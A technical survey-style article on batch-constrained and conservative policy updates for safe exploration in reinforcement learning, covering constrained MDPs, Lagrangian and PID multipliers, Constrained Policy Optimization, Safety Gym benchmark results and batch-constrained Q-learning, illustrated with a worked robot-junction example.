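# Batch-constrained and conservative policy updates for safe exploration in reinforcement learning

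## Learning by trial when errors do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, improves by acting, observing the results and collecting a numerical reward. Batch-constrained and conservative policy updates are methods that limit how far the agent's behaviour can change in each round of learning. They keep the new behaviour close to the agent's own previous behaviour, to recorded data, or to the behaviour of a controller that people have reason to trust. One use for them is safe exploration, the problem of letting an agent try new things without unacceptable harm.

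An agent that learns by trial will sometimes try something dangerous. Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that most successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators, where a bad trial has no real consequences. They expected training to move into the real world as tasks came to involve people and systems too complex to simulate well. A robot might then injure somebody while learning, or a controller might damage a power grid. So far this move has been partial. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation and transferred the result to hardware without further training. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues trained their agent on physical hardware.

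### States, actions and the critic

At every step, the agent picks an *action* based on its *state*, a description of its present situation. The environment returns a *reward* and a next state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, calls these four items together a transition. The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. A good policy collects a large total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now.

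An action can pay well at once and still lead somewhere bad, so the agent needs an estimate of the long run. This estimate is the *critic*. In its most common form it is a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in state s. Many algorithms learn it by small corrections. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards a target:

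Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Because the target contains an estimate, an error in the estimated value of an action in s′ travels back to s. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical loop, in which an agent computes the Q-values of its current policy, switches in every state to the action with the highest value, and repeats. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate is *greedy*.

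Algorithms also differ in the data they can learn from. *On-policy* methods use only transitions that the current policy has just produced and, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes, empty their store of experience after every update. Each update therefore needs new trials, and each trial could do harm. *Off-policy* methods keep past transitions in a *replay buffer*, which drops its oldest entries only when it is full. These transitions can come from earlier versions of the policy, human demonstrations or another system's logs. Reusing them lets the learner get more out of each trial, but its critic has to estimate the value of actions that may be rare in the old data.

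A purely greedy agent may never discover that a neglected action is better, so designers add exploration. The crudest method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that random exploration can repeatedly select the same unsafe actions, which matters most with real robots.

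### A junction with three routes

Greedy action selection can go wrong. In a hypothetical example, a robot at a junction can take any of three routes to its destination, and its owner accepts the robot being wrecked on at most 5% of trips.

| Route | Times tried | Average reward | Failures | Critic's estimate | Probability under current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
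| B | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| C | 0 | none | none | 3.0 | 0.01 |

Route C wrecks the robot half the time, but the data contain no sign of this. The critic is a function fitted to trips on A and B. It still returns a value for inputs unlike those trips, here 3.0 for C, and the gap between such a value and the true one is called *extrapolation error*. A plain greedy learner compares 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0 and picks C every time, so its failure rate rises to 50%, ten times the limit. An exploration bonus, which is extra reward for actions the agent has seldom tried, would raise C's score further. With ε = 0.1, random exploration sends a robot that normally takes A down C on only one trip in thirty, but it keeps doing so after the first wreck.

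The current policy sends the robot down C on one trip in a hundred, so C adds 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5 percentage points, to the policy's failure rate. Such a policy has about a 35% chance of never taking C in 104 trips, so C's absence from the record is not surprising. A's hundred trips without failure put its failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence. B's four trips without failure only put its rate below 53%, so the owner still knows almost nothing about how safe B is.

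### A separate account of harm

One could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the robot breaks. But even if the learner already has C's failure rate right, a penalty of 2 makes route C look worth 3.0 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.0, which is still more than B, so the robot keeps going there. A penalty of 4 lowers C to 1.0, and the robot switches to B. To choose 4 over 2 in advance, the designer would have needed the numbers that the robot was supposed to find out. Ray and colleagues argue more generally that designers cannot determine before training which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may leave the agent unable to learn anything. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not keep the agent within the safety limit while it learns.

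Their proposal was to standardise on the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a second signal, the *cost* c, which marks harm, and a *cost limit* d:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected total cost, both usually with discounting. At the junction, a wreck has cost 1 and d is 0.05. Critics of separating cost from reward object that somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that a rule such as not striking a human carries over from task to task, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. That seems right, but it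 does not address harms that nobody thought to include in the cost.

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to let the penalty adjust itself. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_r(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − d )

Here λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on cost. In practice, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains, an ordinary algorithm trains on the modified reward r − λc while a second update adds a small multiple of J_c(π) − d to λ, keeping λ at or above zero. The weight therefore rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

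At the junction, this method meets the constraint on average, but only after many early failures. Suppose λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.1 times the excess after every trip, while the estimates for C stay at a reward of 3.0 and an expected cost of 0.5. The robot prefers C until 3.0 − 0.5λ drops below 1.5, so λ has to pass 3. Each trip on C adds 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.05) = 0.045, so this takes 67 trips and wrecks about 33 robots. The robot then switches to B. If B is in fact safe, λ falls by 0.005 per trip there, and within a few trips C looks best again. From then on, the robot takes C on one trip in ten, and the long-run failure rate settles at exactly 5%.

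Actual training runs show the same pattern. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed the cost and the multiplier oscillating a quarter of a cycle out of phase throughout training on a simulated task. They note that convergence proofs for such methods had relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Borrowing from control engineering, they made the multiplier respond to the size of the present excess and how fast it is growing, as well as to accumulated past excess. In their experiments, this damped the oscillations and sharply reduced violations. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) extends this approach with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, though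 it has so far been tested only in simulation. Faster reactions shorten the early period of violations but do not eliminate it for an agent that has no estimate of a danger before meeting it.

### Which violations count, and when

A CMDP limits expected total cost, but people don't always mean an average when they talk about safety. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common ways of writing the constraint. Two others are important here. One caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point during a trip. The other, the most demanding formulation, requires every step to be safe with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links this last requirement to planetary exploration and healthcare, and applies it during training as well.

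At the junction, expected cost and failure probability are the same number, because a wreck has a cost of 1 and ends the trip. The two can differ when harm can accumulate during a trip. Suppose one robot strays into a forbidden zone on 1 trip in 100 and stays there for ten steps, while another strays on 10 trips in 100 for a single step each. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per trip, but their failure probabilities are 1% and 10%. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer can therefore enforce a 5% failure limit by capping expected unsafe steps at 0.05, but that cap also rejects the first robot, which fails on only 1% of its trips. Mestres and colleagues also note that a suitable expected-cost constraint can imply the probabilistic one without being equivalent to it, and they extend their method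 to handle failure probability directly. A rule that no unsafe state may ever be entered would exclude even the junction's current policy, which has a failure probability of 0.5%.

When a constraint must hold matters as much as its formula. A *constraint violation*, cost above the limit, can occur during training or in tests of the finished policy, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other. A test of a final policy that takes only route B would miss the 33 wrecks in the multiplier example. Wendl and colleagues' problem statement sets the stricter requirement that J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every training episode n, but tolerates low reward during training.

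To measure safety during training, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training alongside the reward and cost of the final policy. This average counts everything the agent did, but a long safe stretch can mask early failures. A robot that fails on 33 of its first 67 trips and on none of the next 10,000 has an average failure rate of 0.3%, well below a 5% limit, although its failure rate over the first 67 trips was about ten times that limit.

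### What a policy can stay near

Conservative updates try to prevent the jump to C in the first place. They need a measure of how far one policy is from another, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a single state it is

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ π_new(a) ln [ π_new(a) / π_old(a) ]

with the sum over all actions. Take a small change at the junction, from probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The three terms are −0.0487, 0.0555 and 0.0139, and the divergence is about 0.021. The greedy jump to C has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, more than two hundred times as much. The order of the two policies matters, since swapping them in the small example gives 0.017.

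The nearest anchor is the current policy. The learner may choose any new policy within a fixed KL divergence of it, a set known as the *trust region*. For a single choice like the one at the junction, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in failure probability to the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.021 allows a change of up to ten percentage points, although the actual change here is half a point. Starting from a failure rate of 0.5%, the divergence would have to stay under about 0.004 for this bound alone to guarantee the 5% limit. Small changes also add up over repeated updates. If each update doubles the probability of C, four updates raise it from 0.01 to 0.16 and the failure rate to 8%. A trust region only slows the approach to a danger, so the learner still needs some estimate of cost to detect it in time.

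Methods can also use recorded data to constrain a policy. A *batch* is a fixed set of transitions, the *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced it, and the *support* is the set of state-action pairs that policy could have produced. C is technically in the support because its probability is 0.01, not zero. In practice, methods can only estimate the support from what is near the recorded trips. By that standard, A is inside the support, C is outside, and whether B is inside depends on how much evidence the method requires.

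The remaining anchor is a policy known or assumed to be safe, such as one that always takes route A. It can serve as a *baseline policy*, whose performance any new policy must match, or as a *fallback policy*, which takes control when the learning policy is about to become unsafe. Wendl and colleagues use a cautious fallback policy obtained from earlier data or a simulator.

Staying close to an existing policy or dataset is safe only if that policy or the behavior in the data is safe. If the junction robot had started out taking C on nine trips in ten, a small step would have left its failure rate close to 45%. Data from a reckless driver includes reckless actions in its support, so a batch constraint would allow them. The safety theorem of Wendl and colleagues explicitly assumes that the cautious policy meets the cost limit in every model of the environment compatible with the initial knowledge.

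Mestres and colleagues quantify how safety during training depends on the initial policy. Their method adjusts each update to respect an estimated constraint. If the initial policy is safe, they prove that, with high probability, any excess over the limit stays below a small margin throughout training. The margin depends on bias in the estimates and the number of trial runs per update. If the initial policy is unsafe, the excess shrinks gradually towards that margin, by a constant factor per update if the step size is constant. The guarantee weakens as the number of updates grows, and they acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet all of its assumptions. If the factor were 0.99, about 37% of the initial excess could remain after 100 updates. For the robot that starts with a 45% failure rate against a limit of 5%, the bound would then still permit a failure rate of roughly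 20%, even if the margin were zero.

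## Constrained Policy Optimization: small steps from the last policy

A small error in the critic can cause a greedy learner to replace a good policy with a much worse one. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) quotes a standard bound on this loss. If the critic's estimate of each state's value is off by at most ε, switching to the greedy policy lowers the value of any state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε. It is this large because the new policy may choose slightly worse actions at every step, and the losses add up over a horizon of about 100 steps.

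Their alternative, *conservative policy iteration*, goes only part of the way to the greedy policy π′:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π_old(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

To judge π′, they use the *advantage* of an action, which is its value Q(s, a) minus the average value of state s under the current policy. Let M be the average advantage of the actions that π′ would choose, taken over the states that the current policy visits. Mixing in a small share α of π′ then gains about αM/(1 − γ). This estimate ignores that the mixed policy will visit different states, but this matters only if the agent takes one π′ action that leads somewhere new and then another π′ action there. The resulting loss therefore grows with α², while the gain grows with α, so the gain exceeds the loss if α is small enough.

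Kakade and Langford scale values to lie between 0 and R, and prove that α = (1 − γ)M/(4R) improves the policy by at least M²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and M = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the agent follows the greedy policy on one step in 4,000, and each update improves the policy by at least 0.00125. The guarantee requires the greedy policy to be better on average, but not in every state.

Taking small steps from the last policy limits exploration. Kakade and Langford describe a corridor of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and a learner restricted to its own policy's data can't improve before then. Kakade and Langford avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can restart in states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses, which is possible in a simulator but generally not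 with a physical robot. The guarantee that each step improves the policy has also been hard to carry over to neural networks. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), conservative policy iteration still lacked a version for approximated value functions that kept this guarantee.

### From mixtures to trust regions

A mixture policy has to carry all its predecessors along with it. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, found this too unwieldy for practice and extended the bound to any new policy that assigns probabilities to actions. They replaced α with the largest distance between the old and new action probabilities in any state, and then bounded that distance by the KL divergence:

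J_r(new) ≥ L(new) − [4γε/(1 − γ)²] × (largest KL divergence in any state)

L(new) estimates the new policy's performance using the states the old policy visits, and ε here is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. For an unchanged policy, the right-hand side equals the current performance, so an update that maximises that side never makes the policy worse, provided the advantages are exact.

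With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the penalty coefficient is 3,960, so the updates would be tiny. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit δ on the KL divergence, averaged over visited states because a separate limit for every state was impractical. The resulting algorithm, TRPO, maximises L subject to this limit. It loses the strict guarantee of improvement, though performance tended to rise steadily in their experiments. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the original bound in an analysis of reinforcement learning for language models.

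### One update of CPO

None of this involves cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added a cost limit to the trust region. Their algorithm, CPO, first runs the current policy π_k and collects a fresh set of transitions. It then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise the average reward advantage of π

subject to J_c(π_k) + (average cost advantage of π)/(1 − γ) ≤ d

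and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ

The cost advantage of an action is how much more future cost it brings than the current policy's usual behaviour. The left side of the cost constraint therefore estimates the new policy's total cost, and CPO can compute it without running the new policy.

For a neural network with thousands of parameters θ, even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. Writing x for the change in θ, the problem becomes

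maximise gᵀx subject to e + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

where g is the slope of the reward, b is the slope of the cost, and e = J_c(π_k) − d is the present excess over the limit, negative if there is room to spare. The matrix H describes how fast the KL divergence grows in each direction. The solution is

x = (1/μ) H⁻¹ (g − λb)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier on cost, as before, and μ scales the step to fit inside the trust region. If the cost limit does not bind, λ is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO. CPO recomputes λ at every update instead of adjusting its previous value.

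Suppose a policy has two parameters that raise the reward equally, but only the first raises the cost. If H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.01, the trust region is a circle of radius 0.141. Without a cost limit, the best step is 0.1 in each parameter. If the policy has only 0.05 of cost to spare, CPO moves the first parameter by 0.05 and the second by 0.132, and the reward gain is 9% smaller.

Now suppose the policy is 0.2 over its limit. No step inside the circle can remove more than 0.141 of that, so the problem has no solution. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a *recovery step*, the largest allowed move in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

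x = − √( 2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b) ) H⁻¹b

This cuts the excess to 0.059. The next update can bring the cost down to the limit and use the rest of its step to increase reward.

CPO checks either kind of step against the collected data and shortens it until the estimated constraints hold. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin, which they call *cost shaping*. In most of their experiments, they increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 time steps.

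### What the worst-case bound guarantees

If CPO could solve its problem exactly, before the straight-line approximations and with perfect estimates, the cost of the new policy would obey

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The second term is the largest possible constraint violation after one update. Here δ is the KL limit, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because costs accumulate over the horizon, and the other because a changed action can alter which states the agent visits for the rest of the horizon.

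For δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the term is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted total cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound is vacuous. The paper's experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the term to about 563 for the same ε, while their cost limits were 10 or less. Bounds this loose cannot be used to certify a system as safe. Another difficulty is that ε depends on the new policy and on all states, including unvisited ones.

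The formula is more useful as a guide to design. With γ = 0.9, the same numbers give an excess of 1.3, so shortening the horizon makes a far bigger difference than any reasonable change in δ. Reducing δ by a factor of 100 reduces the term by only a factor of 10. The bound also justifies trust-region methods better than the earlier theory did, because it depends on the average KL divergence, which these algorithms limit, rather than the maximum over all states.

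Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that would keep every policy within the cost limit if the first one is. It adds a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence to the predicted cost. For the numbers above, the multiple is 1,400. A policy that is 1 below its cost limit could then move by a KL divergence of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ per update, even if the move had no predicted effect on cost. In practice, they used a KL limit about 20,000 times larger and accepted that policies would satisfy the cost constraint only approximately.

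### The junction with a KL limit

At the junction from the previous section, the current policy takes route C with probability 0.01, and C wrecks the robot half the time. If the KL limit is 0.01 and the probability of route B stays the same, one update can raise the probability of C to about 0.027. That would raise the failure rate from 0.5% to 1.35%, whereas the greedy update would raise it to 50%.

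But the KL limit applies to each step separately, so the policy can still change a lot over many steps. Further full steps raise the probability of taking C to 0.053, 0.087 and 0.130. The failure rate passes the 5% limit at the fourth update, and after ten updates the robot takes C on about half its trips.

Small steps give the learner time to notice the danger. Suppose the robot makes 100 trips between updates. Under the initial policy and the two that follow, the chance of seeing no wreck in 300 trips is about 1%. By the fourth update, the robot has made 400 trips and can expect to have had about nine wrecks. A greedy learner would expect about 50 in its first 100 trips after switching to C. If the cost critic has learned C's failure rate by the fourth update, CPO allows that update to raise the probability of choosing C only to 0.10, where the policy's failure rate is exactly 5%. Because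 this task is a single decision, changes in the states visited add no error to CPO's cost forecast, so its accuracy depends only on the critic. If the critic's data contain no wrecks, or if it fails to attribute a wreck to C, CPO would let the probability of C keep rising.

The policy can also change sharply in rarely visited states, because the limit applies only to the average divergence. Suppose the junction accounts for one in a hundred of the states that the robot visits, and the policy changes only there. An average KL divergence of 0.01 then permits a divergence of 1 at the junction, enough to raise C from 1% to about 36% in a single update. The cost critic also has the least data on rarely visited states.

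Small steps also make recovery slow. If the robot starts by taking C on nine trips in ten, and A otherwise, it needs about fourteen recovery updates with a KL limit of 0.01 to bring its failure rate below 5%, even if every cost estimate is right. The robot has to keep making trips in the meantime.

### CPO's own experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots: a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earns reward by running around a circle with a radius of 10 or 15 units, but incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip that extends 2.5 or 3 units either side of the centre. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The cost limits were 5 or 10 in Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 in Gather. CPO collected between 50,000 and 100,000 steps for each update, with a KL limit of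 0.01. The team ran five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots.

During training, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five robot-task combinations, and with the point mass it followed the limit nearly exactly. The comparison method used the same trust region but an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. It usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but overshot or overcorrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed close to the limit until the ant learned to run, at about update 350, then spiked because the multiplier could not rise quickly enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within its limit but sharply reduced the reward.

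Fixed penalties did even worse. In Ant-Circle, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large costs, while with a weight of 5 the ant never learned to earn any reward. The workable range of weights can therefore be very narrow.

These results are encouraging, but the evidence has limits. Most of the main curves show the shaped cost, which includes the learned warning signal, because CPO constrained that cost. In a separate comparison of the true cost, shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO came close to the limit even without shaping. The competing method's multiplier had a constant learning rate, chosen from two candidates. CPO also needed some tuning. With the ant and the humanoid, the usual estimate of cost advantages exaggerated the slope of the cost and led to unsafe steps until the team changed a setting.

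### Safety Gym and the contrary result

Two years later, a larger test gave the opposite result. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a suite of simulated environments for measuring whether agents satisfy safety constraints during training. Its benchmark set has 18 environments with constraints, built from three robots (a point robot, a car and a four-legged "Doggo"), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The robot has to avoid hazards such as forbidden zones, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of each episode, so memorising one safe path does not help.

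Ray and colleagues allowed an expected 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. They trained the point and car robots for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds each. Besides CPO, they tested TRPO and a related algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), each with and without a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO without constraints scores 1.

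| Method | Reward of finished policy | Constraint violation of finished policy | Average cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

On this measure, CPO's finished policies still had 59% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, while the Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. CPO also earned more than twice as much reward as either Lagrangian method, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks its limit below every agent that meets it. With Doggo, CPO's violation was 1.07, slightly worse than unconstrained PPO's. The Lagrangian methods met the limit there mostly by making almost no progress on the task, with rewards of 0.00 and 0.05.

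Ray and colleagues state that the result contradicts the 2017 paper, of which Joshua Achiam was also lead author. They attribute it to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder. They left out the learned failure predictor used for cost shaping in 2017, which complicates the comparison. The Lagrangian methods met the limit without it, so the omission alone does not explain CPO's failure to do so, but the experiment does not show how CPO would have scored with cost shaping. Ray and colleagues also tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the scores may not be the best each could reach.

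A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of method handle repeated errors differently. If CPO's estimates make a cost reduction look larger than it is, each update falls short, and the next update repeats the error. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier keeps growing while the measured cost is above the limit, whatever the cause. This growth produces the overshoot seen in 2017, but it also corrects a cost that stays above the limit. Ray and colleagues did not test this explanation.

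### Controlling the multiplier

Control engineers have a name for a correction that accumulates past errors: integral control. Stooke and colleagues showed that the usual multiplier update is exactly this. Their faster-reacting version is a standard PID controller (proportional, integral and derivative):

λ = max(0, K_P · excess + K_I · accumulated excess + K_D · rate of increase in cost)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term, and setting K_P and K_D to zero leaves the ordinary method. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results then known on Safety Gym. They also added a way to make the controller insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, which makes it easier to tune.

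*Saute RL* (2022) reports a less favourable comparison, with no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, the average cost per episode during training was 13.7 for PID-Lagrangian, 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 16.8 for CPO, against 19.9 with no constraint. Although PID-Lagrangian had the lowest average, its worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83, compared with 73 for CPO and 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

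Much of the problem seems to come from what these methods constrain. When the same study used an otherwise similar Lagrangian method to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, the mean cost fell to 1.0, though the worst 1% of episodes still had costs of at least 39. Sauté RL adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's state, so the policy can become more cautious as the budget runs out. Its mean cost was 0.2, and at least 99% of its episodes had no cost at all. Its reward was 2.81, slightly below CPO's 2.91. These results come from the inventors of Sauté RL and cover only one task, but the gap is too large for tuning alone to explain.

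### CPO-type methods in later benchmarks

CPO is still a standard baseline, though later work has simplified it. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) avoids CPO's heavy computation with the matrix H. It first finds the best policy that meets the constraint, ignoring the network's form, and then fits the network to that policy. It reports better performance than CPO on a series of robot control tasks while approximately meeting the limits. In applied work, *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) still gives CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods in enforcing constraints as a main reason for using it, citing only the original 2017 paper.

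The benchmarks have also grown. *GUARD* (2023) builds on Safety Gym to compare a wider range of algorithms on one platform. Safety-Gymnasium, Safety Gym's successor, keeps the navigation tasks and adds others in which walking robots must stay below a speed limit. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) use both kinds of task, with cost limits of 10 for navigation and 5 for speed, stricter than the 25 that Ray and colleagues allowed.

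Li and colleagues report that most safe reinforcement learning methods are still on-policy, and that CPO, its simplified successors and PID-Lagrangian have all performed strongly on many benchmarks. They cite OmniSafe, a 2024 benchmark of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, for the finding that off-policy methods struggle to meet cost limits in both training and testing. On-policy methods have an advantage here because the update constrains the same policy that collects the data. But Li and colleagues overstate this advantage when they describe the training limit as naturally satisfied for such methods, since CPO is on-policy and broke its limit on nearly every Safety Gym environment. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trace violations during training in both CPO and PID-Lagrangian to cost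 critics that consistently underestimate costs.

A method can also satisfy its constraint and still do a great deal of harm. A Safety Gym agent that stays exactly at the limit takes 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million. Ray and colleagues saw a basic weakness in methods that use neither a replay buffer nor a model of the environment, because these methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. They therefore considered learning from stored experience or from a model especially promising.

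## Batch-Constrained Q-learning: choosing only actions seen in the data

Training on a fixed batch causes no new accidents, because the agent doesn't act until training is over. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that standard off-policy algorithms can fail badly on such a batch, even though they can learn from another policy's data. Their remedy was to let the agent choose only actions similar to those recorded in the same state. This keeps the policy near whatever mixture of policies collected the data, rather than near the previous policy as in CPO.

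### Where extrapolation error comes from

Extrapolation error enters through the critic's target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), when the policy chooses a next action for which the batch has little or no data. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute it to absent data, model bias and training mismatch.

Absent data is the problem the junction robot had with route C, and it can occur even when the batch records perfect behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves between two states and earns 1 for action a₁ in the first state and nothing otherwise. The batch contains only the best behaviour: a₁ in the first state and a₀ in the second. A method that estimates each action's value from recorded uses of that action therefore has one example of each. With γ = 0.99, it estimates 50.25 for a₁ and 49.75 for a₀, and each value is correct in the state where that action was recorded. But the method applies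 both values in both states, so the agent always picks a₁, even in the second state, where it earns nothing.

Model bias arises when outcomes are random, because the critic treats frequencies in the batch as true probabilities. If the batch contains four trips on route B and all were safe, the critic treats the failure rate as zero, although the true rate could be as high as 53%.

Training mismatch can remain even when every action has some data. The usual training loss averages squared errors over the batch, so frequent actions dominate it. At the junction, an error of 1.0 on each of B's four trips adds as much to the loss as an error of 0.2 on each of A's hundred trips. A policy that switches to B then relies on the estimate that had the least weight in training.

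These errors can go in either direction, but a learner that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. If ten actions are all worth 1.0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 2.5. Each update passes some of this excess back to earlier states, where another maximisation can add to it. *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) still describes offline critics' errors away from the data as large and systematically optimistic.

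An agent that can act corrects such errors by trying the overrated action, getting less reward than it expected and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that this optimism may even help exploration. A learner with a fixed batch can't try the action, so the error stays. Correcting the error by trial can be dangerous, though, since every second trip on C wrecks a robot.

### Three experiments with a one-legged robot

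Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard off-policy algorithm that trains a policy network to output the action its critic rates highest. In each experiment, one DDPG agent collected the data and another learned from that data without acting in the environment.

In the "final buffer" experiment, the collecting agent trained for 1 million steps with heavy random noise on its actions, and a new agent then learned from all the data it had collected. In the "concurrent" experiment, both agents trained at the same time from the same growing buffer. In the "imitation" experiment, a fully trained agent served as the expert and recorded 1 million transitions.

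In all three experiments, the agent that learned only from recorded data performed significantly worse than the one that collected it, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet a large performance gap appeared in every trial. The offline agent chose actions that differed from those in the buffer, and it could not test them. In the imitation experiment, the data contained only expert behaviour, but the agent soon chose other actions whose values its critic overestimated, and failed to learn the task.

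An agent can learn from recorded data alone if the data cover the problem well enough. DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions. Random actions generally do not cover larger problems well enough.

### The tabular rule and its guarantees

Q-learning moves each value estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). For problems small enough to store a separate value for every state-action pair, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed *batch-constrained Q-learning*, which takes the maximum only over actions a′ for which the pair (s′, a′) appears in the batch. In each state, the final policy also chooses only among actions that the batch contains for that state.

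"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" first analyzes ordinary Q-learning on a fixed batch. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of a different decision problem, in which the probability of each transition is how often it followed the same state and action in the batch. An action never recorded in a state keeps its initial value there, however wrong that value is. The batch gives the correct value of a policy for every possible reward function if and only if these frequencies equal the true probabilities for all the states and actions the policy reaches.

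In a deterministic problem, an action in a given state always has the same result, so one recorded transition is enough to give the correct transition probability. The critic can therefore evaluate a policy without error if and only if the policy stays within the recorded state-action pairs. Batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best such policy, given suitable learning rates and a *coherent* batch. A batch is coherent if every recorded next state either ends the episode or has a recorded action, which is always true of complete trajectories. From any state in the batch, the learned policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy, and it can do better by joining the start of one recorded trajectory to the end of another.

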